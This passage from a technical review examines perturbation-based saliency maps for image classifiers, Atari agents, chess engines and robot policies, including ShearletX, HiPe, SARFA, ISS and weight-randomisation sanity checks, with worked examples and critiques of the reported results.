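Kolek and colleagues prove that masking shearlet coefficients can't create new edges. As the scale gets finer, the coefficients shrink very quickly in smooth parts of a picture but slowly at the position and direction of an edge. This difference distinguishes edges mathematically. A mask multiplies every coefficient by at most one, so it can't turn quick shrinking into slow shrinking. Any edge in the explanation must therefore already exist in the original, at the same place and in the same direction. They prove a similar result for wavelets.

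The theorem is about continuous images, which can have detail at infinitely many scales, whereas a digital image has no detail finer than a pixel. The row 8, 2, 2, 2 has an average of 3.5, a coarse difference of 1.5, and fine differences of 3 and 0. Removing the coarse difference gives 6.5, 0.5, 3.5, 3.5, which has an edge in the middle where the original was flat. This example uses Haar wavelets, the crudest kind, and smoother ones should do better. In the CartoonX tests, Haar wavelets were the only type that noticeably changed the explanations, turning them into large square blocks.

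How far the theorem carries over therefore has to be tested. On 500 ImageNet photographs, smooth masks had hallucination scores very close to zero. ShearletX scored somewhat higher on average, but its worst scores were still far below those of unsmoothed pixel masks. Kolek and colleagues show the averages only as points in a plot. Their edge detector is also based on shearlets. They chose it because it found edges more reliably than a standard detector, but one that didn't use shearlets would have made the test more independent.

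The other measure, the conciseness-preciseness score, is the ratio of retained probability to retained information. Unsmoothed masks had outscored smooth ones on it. ShearletX also beat smooth masks, whether information was measured by entropy, by the summed size of the coefficients, or by the summed brightness of the pixels. This held for two classifiers and for smooth masks covering 5%, 10% and 20% of the image.

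I would be cautious about this result for two reasons.

Because the score is a ratio, an explanation that fails can still score well. One that retains 90% of the probability with 10% of the information scores 9, while one that retains 30% of the probability with 2% of the information scores 15, even though it loses most of the label's probability. The brightness measure is also the same quantity as ShearletX's second penalty, so ShearletX was optimised for part of what the test measures.

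The theorem rules out new edges, but deleting old ones can still produce a new shape, and neither score detects this. CartoonX explained why a classifier labelled a dog on a leopard-patterned chair "Egyptian cat". The explanation joined the dog's head to parts of the chair, which formed a cat's torso and legs. The classifier may have responded to that cat shape, but a search that can delete edges until the classifier outputs "cat" could also have created it. The hallucination score would be zero in both cases. A useful control would be to run the same search for a label the classifier did not choose, such as "teapot". If that search also produced a convincing teapot, the cat shape would be weak evidence of what the classifier responded to.

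ShearletX is slow as well. With a small classifier it took 54 seconds per image, compared with 12 for a smooth mask and 8 for the wavelet version with the same brightness penalty. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues, 2024) skips the search and computes the gradient of the class score with respect to the wavelet coefficients. Its better variant averages the gradients as all the coefficients grow together from a blank baseline to their real values. It therefore covers more than tiny changes to the image, but it never removes one part while keeping the rest. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, this variant had an insertion score of 0.447 and a deletion score of 0.049, compared with 0.364 and 0.303 for Grad-CAM. Adding up the importance at each scale showed that networks trained to resist adversarial attacks rely more on coarse structure than an ordinary network does.

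### Regions that follow the picture

The sampling ratio depends on the number of regions, not their shape. Fifty regions with pixel-precise outlines need about as many masks as fifty squares, so it makes sense to fit the regions to the image. Even random irregular shapes help when there are few regions. When Sakowicz replaced RISE's squares with random polygons and matched the blur, the deletion score improved from 0.1257 to 0.1091 with 16 cells, but only from 0.0928 to 0.0904 with 81.

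LIME's superpixels follow colour boundaries, which works if the network's evidence has the same boundaries. *ShapBPT* (Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, 2026) points out that LIME cannot correct a wrong segmentation. If the segmentation merges the Breakout ball with the background, more runs will not separate them.

Their own method, ShapBPT, keeps the boundaries adjustable. It starts from single pixels and repeatedly merges the two neighbouring regions with the smallest distance,

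$$\text{dist} = (\text{colour range})^2 \times \text{area} \times \sqrt{\text{perimeter}}$$

where the squared ranges are summed over the colour channels and all three quantities describe the merged region. The merges form a tree, with the whole picture at the top. The method then works downwards, always splitting the region with the largest total Shapley value, until it has used up its budget of runs.

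Each further level of a full tree multiplies the number of runs by four. Repeatedly halving an 84 × 84 frame takes 11 cuts to reach a region of 2 × 2 pixels, and a full tree of that depth would need about 4 million runs. A colour-based tree should reach the ball in far fewer cuts. Merging areas of one flat colour carries no penalty, while merging the ball with the large black background carries a high one, so the ball stays separate until near the top of the tree.

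The same rule fails for a gap in the wall. The gap is as black as the empty space below it, so the two merge early, and the map can't easily give them separate scores. ShapBPT assumes that pixels of similar colour matter about equally, but in Breakout a black pixel in the wall may matter far more than one in the middle of the screen. In a study with 20 participants, people preferred ShapBPT's explanations, but this is only evidence that the explanations are plausible.

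*Believe The HiPe* (Cooper, Arandjelović and Harrison, 2021) uses squares and limits further model runs to the high-scoring ones. Its method, HiPe, first hides large overlapping squares one at a time, filling each with its own average colour. It then splits only the squares whose score reaches the midpoint between the lowest and highest scores so far, and repeats this down to features of about 2 × 2 pixels. If hiding the ball's square lowers the output by 0.30 and hiding the paddle's square lowers it by 0.10, HiPe splits only the ball's square, so the map shows the ball in detail and the paddle as a large block.

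On the MSCOCO photographs, Cooper and colleagues report:

| Method | Insertion | Deletion | Pointing game | Seconds per map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiPe | 0.68 | 0.43 | 54.6% | 0.94 |
| RISE | 0.65 | 0.40 | 55.6% | 25.87 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 0.63 | 0.45 | 55.7% | 53.4 |

In one photograph, HiPe found a fork that both other methods missed, probably because it was too small for their settings. HiPe assumes that hiding anything important along with its surroundings has a visible effect. This assumption fails for the "either" agent if its two patches are far apart, since hiding one square at a time never removes both. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that HiPe misses such joint effects and that RISE, with enough masks, can capture them.

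Smoothing the edges of the squares also made HiPe's scores slightly worse, which qualifies the case for smooth masks. HiPe tries squares in a fixed pattern and never adjusts their shape to raise an output, so it can do little to exploit artifacts. The danger of artifacts seems to come mostly from combining sharp masks with an optimiser.

Object-shaped masks reduce coarseness the most, because their outlines are as sharp as the object detector allows. Zuo and colleagues describe a 2018 method by Iyer and others that identifies the objects in a game frame and covers them with a constant grey. With five objects, say the ball, the paddle, the wall, the score and the remaining lives, there are only 32 combinations, so a researcher can run them all and compute exact Shapley values. But somebody has to decide what counts as an object, and a gap in the wall probably won't be on the list. If the agent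 relies on the gap, the map will spread the credit over the listed objects or show nothing.

### Whether a finer map is a more faithful one

A finer map is not necessarily more faithful. HiPe's maps are finer than RISE's and do better on insertion but worse on deletion. Sakowicz's scores improve with smaller cells until there are too few masks. ShearletX does well on the measures its inventors designed, but their insertion and deletion tests compare it only with gradient-based methods, on 50 photographs. Its insertion curve also rises quickly and then collapses, because the mask doesn't rank the coefficients it left out.

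A finer map can also mislead in more ways. A 7 × 7 map of the Breakout frame has 49 scores, each based on about 2,000 masks that keep the cell and another 2,000 that hide it. If the cell containing the ball and the edge of the paddle is red, that is good evidence that the output depends on something in those 144 pixels, but the map doesn't show whether it depends on the ball. A pixel-level map may appear to show this, but its detail may come from noise, the mask shape an optimiser produced, or the colour boundaries that a segmentation followed.

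Testing a specific interpretation of a coarse map directly often takes less computation than making a finer map. Three extra runs can separate the effect of the ball from that of the paddle in a given frame: one with only the ball painted black, one with only the paddle painted black, and one with an equally large patch of some other object painted black. Doing this for every pixel would take thousands of times as many masks.

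## Explaining an action instead of a label

A perturbation method compares a number before and after the input is changed. For a classifier, this number is nearly always the probability of a label. An agent has several outputs that could be compared, and they can respond to different parts of the frame. Blurring the ball in Breakout may change where the paddle goes but hardly affect the agent's estimate of its return, while blurring the bricks may do the opposite.

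Anyone with access to the network's internals can also measure a perturbation's effect there. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) measures how a local blur changes the activations of a hidden layer. The resulting map marks everything that affects the layer, even if it doesn't affect the action.

### Blurring one spot at a time

Researchers usually compare new methods for agents with the one that Greydanus and colleagues published in 2018. In their agents, the actor outputs the action logits and the critic outputs the state value. The method works as follows:

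1. Make a blurred copy $A(x)$ of the current 80 × 80 frame $x$, using a Gaussian blur with a width of 3 pixels.
2. Pick a pixel and build a mask $m$ that is lowest there and rises smoothly towards 1 further away. The dip has the shape of a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 pixels.
3. Mix the two pictures: $x' = m \odot x + (1-m) \odot A(x)$. Only the area around the chosen pixel is now blurred.
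4. Run the network on $x'$ and compare its logits $z'$ and state value $V'$ with the originals.
5. Repeat this for every fifth pixel in each direction, which takes 256 runs, and enlarge the result to the size of the frame.

The policy and the state value each have their own score:

$$S_\pi = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a (z_a - z'_a)^2 \qquad S_V = \tfrac{1}{2}(V - V')^2$$

In the earlier Breakout example, the logits for doing nothing, firing, moving right and moving left were 0, 0, 1.95 and 0. If blurring the ball changes them to 0.3, 0, 0.95 and 0.4, the probability of "right" falls from 0.70 to 0.40 and the policy score is ½(0.09 + 0 + 1 + 0.16) = 0.625.

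Squaring removes the sign, so a bright spot could be a reason for or against the action. The policy score also covers all actions at once, so it would be the same if the agent had chosen a different one.

Using logits can also give a high score to a region that has no effect on the action probabilities. Suppose blurring some other region raises all four logits by 1. The probabilities stay the same, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits, but the policy score is 2, three times the score of the ball. Greydanus and colleagues chose logits because they gave sharper maps than probabilities. Subtracting the average logit before comparing would fix this problem while still using logits.

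The actor's and critic's maps looked very different. For a trained Breakout agent, the actor's map marked the ball and the paddle. The critic's map was fairly empty in one frame, but 20 frames later it marked the far left of the brick wall, where the agent was starting to dig a tunnel, and it kept marking that area for the next 70 frames. In Space Invaders, the actor's map marked an alien while the agent was aiming, and the critic's map marked the same alien later, shortly before the shot that earned the points.

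A map from Pong was more surprising. Just before a shot that the opponent could not return, the policy depended on the agent's own paddle and hardly on anything else, including the ball. Greydanus and colleagues conclude that the agent had learned a fixed sequence of moves that works because the game is deterministic. There is another possibility. The agent has a memory of earlier frames, and the method blurs only the current one, so the agent may have known where the ball was without seeing it clearly. (In a brief experiment on that memory, its influence was greatest just before the ball reached the paddle.)

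The maps also helped find faults. Some weak Ms. Pac-Man agents responded to the corridors of the maze but not to the ghosts, so Greydanus and colleagues checked the rewards and found that the agent lost no points when a ghost caught it.

### A test with a planted cue

Such maps are hard to check because nobody knows what an ordinary agent relies on. Greydanus and colleagues therefore trained agents to rely on a cue they had planted. They added a row of "hint pixels" to the top of each frame, in which one bright pixel marked the action that an expert agent was most likely to choose. Then they trained new agents to imitate the expert. A control group received hint pixels with random values, so these agents had to learn from the game itself.

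After three million frames, all the agents scored at or above human level, and the researchers could not tell the two groups apart by watching them play. In all three games, the saliency maps clearly showed that the agents with useful hints depended on the hint pixels, while the control agents depended on the game itself.

This is good evidence that the method can expose a shortcut, but the case was fairly easy. The hints sat at the edge of the screen, away from everything else, so a blur could remove them without touching the ball. They were also nearly sufficient on their own. If an agent could use either the hints or the ball equally well, both could be missing from the map, as happened with the "either" agent.

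To find out whether the maps help non-experts, Greydanus and colleagues surveyed 31 students. The students watched a Breakout agent of each kind, first without saliency maps and then with them, and said which had the more robust strategy:

| Answer | Video only | Video with saliency map |
|---|---|---|
| Control agent | 35.5% | 58.1% |
| Agent with useful hints | 48.4% | 25.8% |
| Can't tell | 16.1% | 16.1% |

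Of the 31 students, 11 chose the control agent before seeing the maps and 18 chose it afterwards. Before seeing the maps, 67.7% said the other agent mainly used the ball, and afterwards 67.7% said it mainly used the hint pixels. All the students saw the plain videos first, so some of the improvement could come from watching the agents a second time. Even with the maps, 13 students did not choose the control agent.

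### Hiding whole objects

Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, hide objects instead of spots. Their program finds each object by comparing the screen with small template pictures, such as a ghost or a cherry. It paints the object over in the background colour and measures the change in the Q-value of the chosen action $\hat a$:

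$$w = Q(s, \hat a) - Q(s_o, \hat a)$$

Here $s_o$ is the frame without the object. Unlike the score of Greydanus and colleagues, $w$ has a sign. It is positive when the object raises the expected return, as a pellet might, and negative when the object lowers it, as a ghost might. A frame with ten objects needs only eleven runs, one for the original and one for each object.

However, an object can be good without being a reason for the action. *Transparency in Deep Reinforcement Learning Networks* (Sundar, 2018) applied a later version of the method to a frame in which Pac-Man went left. This version reverses the sign and fills the gap left by an object from the pixels around it. Pellets above and to the left supported "left", but so did a row of pellets reached by going down and then right. This makes sense because a Q-value includes all later rewards, and Pac-Man can go left now and eat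 the other pellets afterwards. Those pellets would probably raise the Q-value of "right" as well, so they may do little to explain why the agent went left.

Iyer and colleagues tested their maps on 40 people. After watching a short clip of Ms. Pac-Man, half saw three screenshots of the final moments and the other half saw three object saliency maps. Both groups then predicted Pac-Man's next move. The map group was right 58.0% of the time and the screenshot group 56.5%, not a significant difference. The groups differed much more on some clips. In one, 75% of the screenshot group expected Pac-Man to go left for a cherry, while 60% of the map group correctly expected it to continue down towards some pellets. The maps did not show the walls or what each object was, so a fairer test might have given people the map and the screenshot together.

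The agent in this study received the screen plus extra channels that marked the position of each type of object. Its dependence on objects is therefore weak evidence that an ordinary agent, trained on pixels alone, divides the screen in the same way.

### SARFA: separating the chosen action from the others

*Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) uses chess to illustrate the problem with both earlier scores. In one position, the program Stockfish, playing White, moves a bishop to b6, where it traps Black's rook and queen. White's own queen plays no part in the trap, but removing it makes every move worse for White. The Q-value of the bishop move therefore drops, and the queen looks important. Removing a black pawn on c6 makes another bishop move more attractive, which changes the policy as a whole, so the pawn looks important too.

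Their method, SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), combines two quantities to avoid these errors. The first is specificity, which measures whether the change hurts the chosen action more than the others. Puri and colleagues convert the Q-values into shares with a softmax and take the drop in the chosen action's share:

$$P(s,\hat a) = \frac{e^{Q(s,\hat a)}}{\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}} \qquad \Delta p = P(s,\hat a) - P(s',\hat a)$$

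If removing the white queen lowers every Q-value by the same amount, the shares don't change and $\Delta p$ is zero.

The second quantity, relevance, measures whether the change leaves the other actions alone. It uses a softmax without the chosen action, $P_{\text{rem}}$, and the KL divergence between the shares after and before the change:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \sum_{a \neq \hat a} P_{\text{rem}}(s',a) \ln \frac{P_{\text{rem}}(s',a)}{P_{\text{rem}}(s,a)} \qquad K = \frac{1}{1 + D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$$

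$K$ is 1 if the other actions keep their relative shares, and it approaches 0 as those shares change more. The SARFA score is the harmonic mean of the two quantities:

$$S = \frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K + \Delta p}$$

A harmonic mean is close to zero if either quantity is close to zero. An ordinary average would give the white queen a score of 0.5, because $\Delta p$ is 0 and $K$ is 1. On a set of chess puzzles, the harmonic mean also worked better than the average, the geometric mean and the minimum.

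Suppose an agent has three actions with Q-values 2, 1 and 0 and chooses the first. Its share is 0.665. Without the first action, the second and third have shares of 0.731 and 0.269. The following three perturbations show how the scores differ.

- The first lowers all three Q-values by 1. The shares stay the same, so $\Delta p = 0$, $K = 1$ and the SARFA score is 0.
- The second lowers only the chosen action, from 2 to 0. Its share falls to 0.212, so $\Delta p = 0.453$. The other two actions keep their relative shares, so $K = 1$ and the score is 0.906/1.453, or about 0.62.
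- The third raises only the third action, from 0 to 3. The chosen action's share falls to 0.245, so $\Delta p = 0.420$. The shares of the other two change to 0.119 and 0.881, which gives $D_{\mathrm{KL}} = 0.829$, $K = 0.547$ and a score of about 0.48.

The table compares this with the earlier scores. It replaces the logits in Greydanus and colleagues' policy score with Q-values and uses the largest Q-value as the state value.

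| New Q-values | Action now preferred | Iyer | Greydanus, policy | Greydanus, value | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, −1 | first | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 0 | second | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 2, 1, 3 | third | 0 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 0.48 |

Only SARFA gives a score of zero to the first perturbation, which doesn't affect the agent's choice. The Q-value difference doesn't reflect the third perturbation, although the agent now prefers another action. The value score is the same in all three cases because the largest Q-value changes by 1 each time. The policy score would do better with probabilities instead of logits. It would then be 0, 0.17 and 0.27, so part of the problem that SARFA solves comes from using logits.

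The third row also shows a weakness in SARFA. By Puri and colleagues' definition of relevance, this region should score low, because hiding it affects only an action the agent did not take. But the relevance term reduces the score only slightly, from the 0.59 it would be with $K$ set to 1. If the perturbation raised the third action to 10 instead of 3, the score would increase to 0.52. The third action starts with a share of 0.269 among the alternatives, so the KL divergence can't exceed ln(1/0.269) = 1.31, and $K$ can't fall below 0.43.

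Whether such a region should score low is also debatable. Suppose a ghost blocks the left corridor and Pac-Man goes right. Hiding the ghost makes "left" attractive but may not change the Q-value of "right". The ghost explains why the agent didn't go left, though not what is good about going right. For someone who wants to know why the agent preferred one action to another, the saliency map should probably highlight the ghost.

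The formula has two practical problems. If hiding a region makes the chosen action more likely, $\Delta p$ is negative and the harmonic mean no longer makes sense, so the method needs a separate rule for evidence against the action. The score also depends on how many points a game awards. If the Q-values in the second row were a hundred times smaller, the agent would still make the same choices, but its SARFA score would fall from 0.62 to 0.009. Dividing the Q-values by a typical difference between the Q-values of different actions would reduce this problem, but someone has to choose the divisor.

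Puri and colleagues say SARFA needs only an agent's Q-values, but for their Atari comparisons they used agents trained by Greydanus and colleagues, which output logits and a state value. Presumably the logits took the place of Q-values. On frames from Breakout, Pong and Space Invaders, SARFA marked smaller areas than the older method, though these were not necessarily the right areas.

### Chess players as judges

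Chess suits these methods well because removing a piece usually leaves a position that could occur in a game, whereas a partly blurred Atari screen would not occur in play. Puri and colleagues gave 40 chess players 15 puzzles, some with a saliency map for Stockfish's move and some without. The players had Elo ratings between 1600 and 2000, which is strong club level.

| Map shown | Puzzles solved | Average time |
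|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7% | 77.5 s |
| SARFA | 72.4% | 67.0 s |
| Greydanus | 40.8% | 71.0 s |
| Iyer | 24.6% | 102.3 s |

The results suggest that a poor map can be worse than none, perhaps because it directs players to the wrong pieces. But the paper is inconsistent about the last row. According to the text, Iyer and colleagues' maps were marginally better than no map, but in the table, players with those maps solved fewer than half as many puzzles as those with no map. The introduction reports a gain of nearly 25% in accuracy and 31% in time over existing approaches, which is also hard to derive from the table. SARFA's advantage over no map is plausible, but the exact numbers for the other methods deserve less trust. The table also has no error bars.

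Even a clean result would mainly show that the maps are useful, not that they are faithful. Each puzzle has one correct move, so a map that marks the pieces involved in that move gives solvers a hint even if it doesn't reflect how Stockfish found the move.

The second chess test has a similar limitation because, like the pointing game, it mainly measures plausibility. Three experts rated above 2200 marked the important pieces in 100 puzzles, and a majority vote settled disagreements. SARFA's agreement with them was impressive. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.92, which means that a randomly chosen important piece scored higher than a randomly chosen unimportant one about 92% of the time. The figure stayed at 0.92 after Puri and colleagues removed a piece that the experts considered unimportant.

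Puri and colleagues also list what their maps can't show. An empty square or an open file may be the reason for a chess move, but there is no piece there to remove. The gap in the Breakout wall poses the same problem. They suggest that future work could add pieces to empty squares. The method also can't remove a king, because the resulting position would be illegal. It removes only one piece at a time, so it ignores combinations of pieces.

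In *Reconstructing Actions To Explain Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020) compute a map for every available action and label each pixel with the action it supports most. They then take a vote over the pixels near the agent, and the explanation succeeds if the winning action is the one the agent took. In tests on several Atari games, votes based on perturbation maps matched the agent's actions better than votes based on gradient maps.

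However, people chose the rule for what counts as "near". It uses the distance from the agent in Pac-Man and the number of bricks in the way in Breakout. Chen and colleagues introduced the rule because distant food and ghosts sometimes received very high scores, which conflicts with what people know about the game. But the agent may have depended on those objects, in which case the rule makes the explanation more plausible and less faithful.

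### Actions without a list

Robot policies have no short list of actions to compare. *Embodied Interpretability* (Zhang et al.) uses the robot model π0.5 with eight outputs per time step, seven for the arm's joints and one for the gripper. The model plans 16 steps at a time, so a single decision consists of 128 numbers, which a saliency map needs to reduce to one.

*STAR* (2026) averages the planned actions and measures how strongly each pixel pushes the result in the direction the policy chose. It does this with gradients. The alternative for perturbation methods is to measure how far the whole action moves when part of the image is hidden. The Interventional Significance Score (ISS) of Zhang and colleagues takes this approach and combines it with RISE-style masks:

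1. Draw 100 random masks on a 7 × 7 grid and enlarge them to the size of the image. Each cell stays visible with probability $p = 0.3$.
2. Replace the hidden parts of the camera images $V$ with a blurred version, and run the policy on each masked version $\tilde V_k$.
3. Measure the squared distance between the new action and the original action $a^*$.
4. For each pixel, add up the distances over the masks that hid it, and divide by the expected number of such masks.

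$$S = \frac{1}{N(1-p)} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \left\| \pi(\tilde V_k) - a^* \right\|^2 (1 - m_k)$$

Unlike RISE, ISS averages over the masks that hide a pixel, not the masks that keep it. (The paper is inconsistent about $p$. The algorithm calls it the keep probability, as here, but the table of settings calls it the mask ratio, which would mean that each mask hides 30% of the image instead of 70%.)

Like RISE, ISS gives irrelevant pixels a score above zero, equal to the average change over all masks. Zhang and colleagues point out that this doesn't affect the ranking of the pixels, but chance does, because there are only 100 masks. With $p = 0.3$, about 70 of them hide any given cell, with a standard deviation of 4.6, so the scores of two equally important cells can easily differ by several per cent. Dividing by the actual number of masks that hid each cell would remove this error, as it would in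 RISE. Zhang and colleagues decided against this because the number could be close to zero, but that is very unlikely when the expected number is 70.

### What the squared distance assumes

Zhang and colleagues originally define ISS as the KL divergence between the policy's action distributions with and without the hidden region. They show that this is the same as the squared distance, up to a constant, if both distributions are Gaussian with the same fixed variance $\sigma^2$:

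$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \frac{1}{2\sigma^2} \left\| \mu - \mu' \right\|^2$$

Here $\mu$ and $\mu'$ are the average actions before and after the change. A Gaussian has a single peak, but a robot often has more than one good option. Suppose the policy passes an obstacle on the left (−1) or right (+1) with equal probability. If it happens to output −1 on the original image and +1 on a masked one, the squared distance is 4, although the distribution may not have changed.

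Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and restrict their claims to tasks with one dominant movement. The limitation still matters for π0.5, which generates actions by flow matching, a method that starts from random noise and refines it. Agrawal and colleagues note that developers use such decoders partly because they represent several possible movements better than simpler decoders do.

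Random noise can make two runs on the same image give different actions, so some of the distance has nothing to do with the mask. Agrawal and colleagues avoid this by starting both runs from the same noise. The algorithm in Zhang and colleagues' paper doesn't include this step. If the noise did differ between runs, it would add about the same amount to every region's score on average, making the map noisier without favouring any region.

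### Results on a robot model

To test ISS, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on 18 simulated tasks and evaluated it on those and 23 new ones. The simulator labels every pixel as part of the robot, part of something needed for the task, or a "nuisance" such as the background. The nuisance mass ratio is the share of a map's highest-scoring part that falls on nuisance pixels.

Tasks with a higher ratio had lower success rates, with a correlation of −0.77 when Zhang and colleagues used the top 10% of each map. They tried five cut-offs and highlighted this one, which gave the strongest correlation. The calculation also counts each task five times, once per random seed, although success rates hardly differed between seeds for many tasks, so the evidence is closer to 41 points than to 205. The policy succeeded on 59% of trials on familiar tasks but only 24% on new ones. Unfamiliarity could cause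 both the failures and the attention to the background, so the correlation doesn't establish that relying on the background makes the robot fail.

A second test altered only the nuisance regions, by changing their texture, warping them or hiding patches of them. If a map is faithful, it should change more when the action changes more. The correlations between the two changes were:

| Alteration | ISS | Attention weights | Token norms |
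|---|---|---|---|
| Texture | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Warping | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| Patches | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.40 |

The two alternatives take their scores directly from the network's image encoder. Attention weights measure how much the encoder uses a patch when it processes other parts of the image, and token norms measure the size of a patch's internal representation. ISS wins every comparison, but it has an advantage because it is calculated from changes in the action.

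In a third test, Zhang and colleagues added random noise to the nuisance regions and checked whether the maps stayed the same. The cosine similarity between the maps was 0.995 for ISS, 0.959 for attention weights and 0.999 for token norms. These values are weaker evidence of stability than they seem, because two maps with high scores everywhere have a cosine similarity close to 1 even if their peaks are in different places, and ISS gives every pixel a positive floor.

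One ISS map takes 5.18 seconds to compute, about 66 times as long as choosing an action. The method is too slow to monitor a robot as it moves, but it can explain a recording. Computing maps for only some frames and interpolating the rest can save time.

A large change in the action can be harmless. Agrawal and colleagues compared their gradient maps with attention maps on 50 simulated tasks. When they masked the top 20% to 80% of image patches, masking by attention changed the action more than masking by gradient at every level they tested. But when the robot carried out the altered actions, masking the top 30% of patches by gradient reduced success to 6.6%, compared with 17.0% for the better of two attention maps. This is probably because a robot can recover from a big detour through empty space, while a small error next to a handle can ruin the task.

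Task success is a more meaningful output in such cases. *VLA-Trace* can use it because only a few masks are compared. With the 100 masks of ISS, a single map would need at least 100 complete episodes, and the map would no longer explain one particular action.

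## Testing whether a map is faithful to the agent

A map of what an agent depends on should change when the agent changes. If someone replaces all the weights of the Breakout agent with random numbers, the agent can no longer play. If the map still marks the ball and the paddle afterwards, it can't have been showing what the agent had learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) turned this idea into a test for image classifiers.

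### Scrambling the weights

The test has four steps:

1. Make a saliency map for the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the output layer with random numbers and make the map again.
3. Randomise the next layer down as well, make another map, and continue until the whole network is random.
4. Compare each new map with the original, using rank correlation and measures of visual similarity.

In a second version, Adebayo and colleagues randomise one layer at a time and leave the others intact. In a third, they train a network on randomly shuffled labels until it has memorised them, then compare its maps with those of a network that learned the true labels.

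Among gradient-based methods, plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the checks. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, gave nearly the same map however many layers were randomized. Methods that multiply the gradient by the pixel's brightness were harder to judge. Their maps of a bird still looked like the bird after several blocks of layers had been randomized, although the rank correlation between the original and new signed scores had already dropped to about zero.

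Breakout would make this last problem worse. A black pixel has brightness zero, so the product is zero whatever the weights are. The map therefore always outlines the bricks, the ball and the paddle. Adebayo and colleagues compare such methods with an edge detector, which uses no network but still produces pictures that look like explanations.

The randomisation check can rule out a method but can't show that its maps are right. A method can pass because its maps are noisy. RISE maps made with few masks differ from run to run even when the network is unchanged, so they will also differ after the network is randomised. A fair comparison therefore needs a second map of the original network, made with new masks.

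Whether a method fails the test can also depend on the images. *Sanity Checks* used ordinary datasets, while *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) built images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation and plain gradients both passed on these images. When an image has only one object, a trained and a random network may both produce a map of that object, so the test has little difference to detect.

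### An output layer that hardly mattered

Huber and colleagues seem to have been the first to apply the check to a range of perturbation methods, which they did for Atari agents. They trained four networks of the kind Mnih and colleagues introduced, which output Q-values. The agents played Breakout and Space Invaders very well and Frostbite and Ms. Pac-Man badly. Huber and colleagues then compared five methods on 1,000 frames from each game: occlusion, RISE, LIME, SARFA and the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues.

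Most of the maps changed about as much as those of the best gradient methods. LIME's maps looked suspicious on one measure, which compares the edges in two maps, but this was probably a false alarm. LIME divides a frame into the same superpixels whatever the network's weights are, so the edges stay in the same places.

A more serious problem with the Greydanus maps was that they depended little on the weights of the output layer, which turns the network's internal features into Q-values. Using black circles instead of blurred ones made almost no difference, but scoring only the chosen action, as occlusion does, fixed the problem.

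Huber and colleagues suggest that the original score measures a general disturbance across all the actions. Some algebra supports this. Let $h$ and $h'$ be the last hidden layer's values before and after blurring, and let $W$ be the weights of the output layer. The score is then

$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\left\| W(h - h') \right\|^2$$

If the weights in $W$ are random, with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, the expected score for $n$ actions is $\tfrac{1}{2} n \sigma^2 \|h - h'\|^2$. Suppose blurring the ball changes the hidden layer by 2 and blurring a brick changes it by 0.5. The ball then scores 16 times as high on average, even though the output weights contain no information about the game. The change in a single action's Q-value can be positive or negative, and with random weights it averages zero for both regions. Scrambling the output layer therefore reorders a map of one action much more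 than a map of all actions.

A bright spot on a Greydanus map in the previous section shows that blurring that spot disturbs the network's internal features, but it may reveal little about why those features led to one action instead of another.

### Restoring a frame 84 pixels at a time

Huber and colleagues tested how good the maps were with an insertion test that restored 84 of a frame's 7,056 pixels at a time. They ran it once with the pixels not yet restored set to black and once with them set to uniform random noise.

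They also tracked two outputs, the Q-value of the chosen action and its advantage, which they estimated by subtracting the average Q-value of all the actions. In Ms. Pac-Man, Q-values ranged from about 1 in some frames to about 50 in others, so they divided each Q-value by the Q-value for the complete frame. They didn't rescale the advantages. Rescaling every curve to run from 0 to 1 made the results far more erratic, because the agents sometimes assigned a higher value to a fully hidden frame than to the complete one, which turned the curve upside down.

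Every method has settings such as patch size or number of masks. Huber and colleagues tried 4,918 combinations on ten frames and kept the best ones that took at most three seconds per map. This limit disadvantaged RISE, which used 1,000 masks on an 8 × 8 grid, a quarter of the smallest number of masks that Petsiuk and colleagues used.

These are the average areas under the curve with black replacement, with standard deviations over the 1,000 frames. Higher is better. The LIME column uses SLIC, one of three superpixel methods tested.

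| Game and output | Occlusion | Greydanus | SARFA | RISE | LIME | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man, Q-value | 3.08 ± 3.2 | 0.66 ± 0.8 | 0.83 ± 1.8 | 1.01 ± 1.8 | 2.47 ± 4.4 | 0.53 ± 0.8 |
| Pac-Man, advantage | 1.23 ± 1.6 | 0.15 ± 0.3 | 1.70 ± 0.8 | 0.21 ± 0.4 | 0.67 ± 0.5 | 0.06 ± 0.3 |
| Breakout, Q-value | 3.16 ± 4.2 | 3.04 ± 4.2 | 1.97 ± 2.0 | 3.39 ± 4.2 | 6.12 ± 9.7 | 2.13 ± 3.1 |
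| Breakout, advantage | 0.02 ± 0.5 | 0.19 ± 0.6 | 0.53 ± 1.1 | 0.29 ± 0.6 | 0.71 ± 1.4 | 0.07 ± 0.2 |
| Frostbite, Q-value | 5.65 ± 3.1 | 0.58 ± 0.2 | 1.53 ± 1.6 | 2.40 ± 1.7 | 3.25 ± 2.5 | 0.51 ± 0.4 |
| Frostbite, advantage | 0.59 ± 0.9 | 0.20 ± 0.2 | 1.22 ± 0.9 | 0.25 ± 0.3 | 0.26 ± 0.3 | 0.16 ± 0.2 |
| Space Invaders, Q-value | 1.01 ± 0.2 | 0.73 ± 0.1 | 0.74 ± 0.2 | 0.89 ± 0.1 | 1.11 ± 0.3 | 0.56 ± 0.1 |
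| Space Invaders, advantage | 0.28 ± 0.4 | 0.26 ± 0.3 | 0.59 ± 0.4 | 0.21 ± 0.2 | 0.29 ± 0.2 | 0.13 ± 0.2 |

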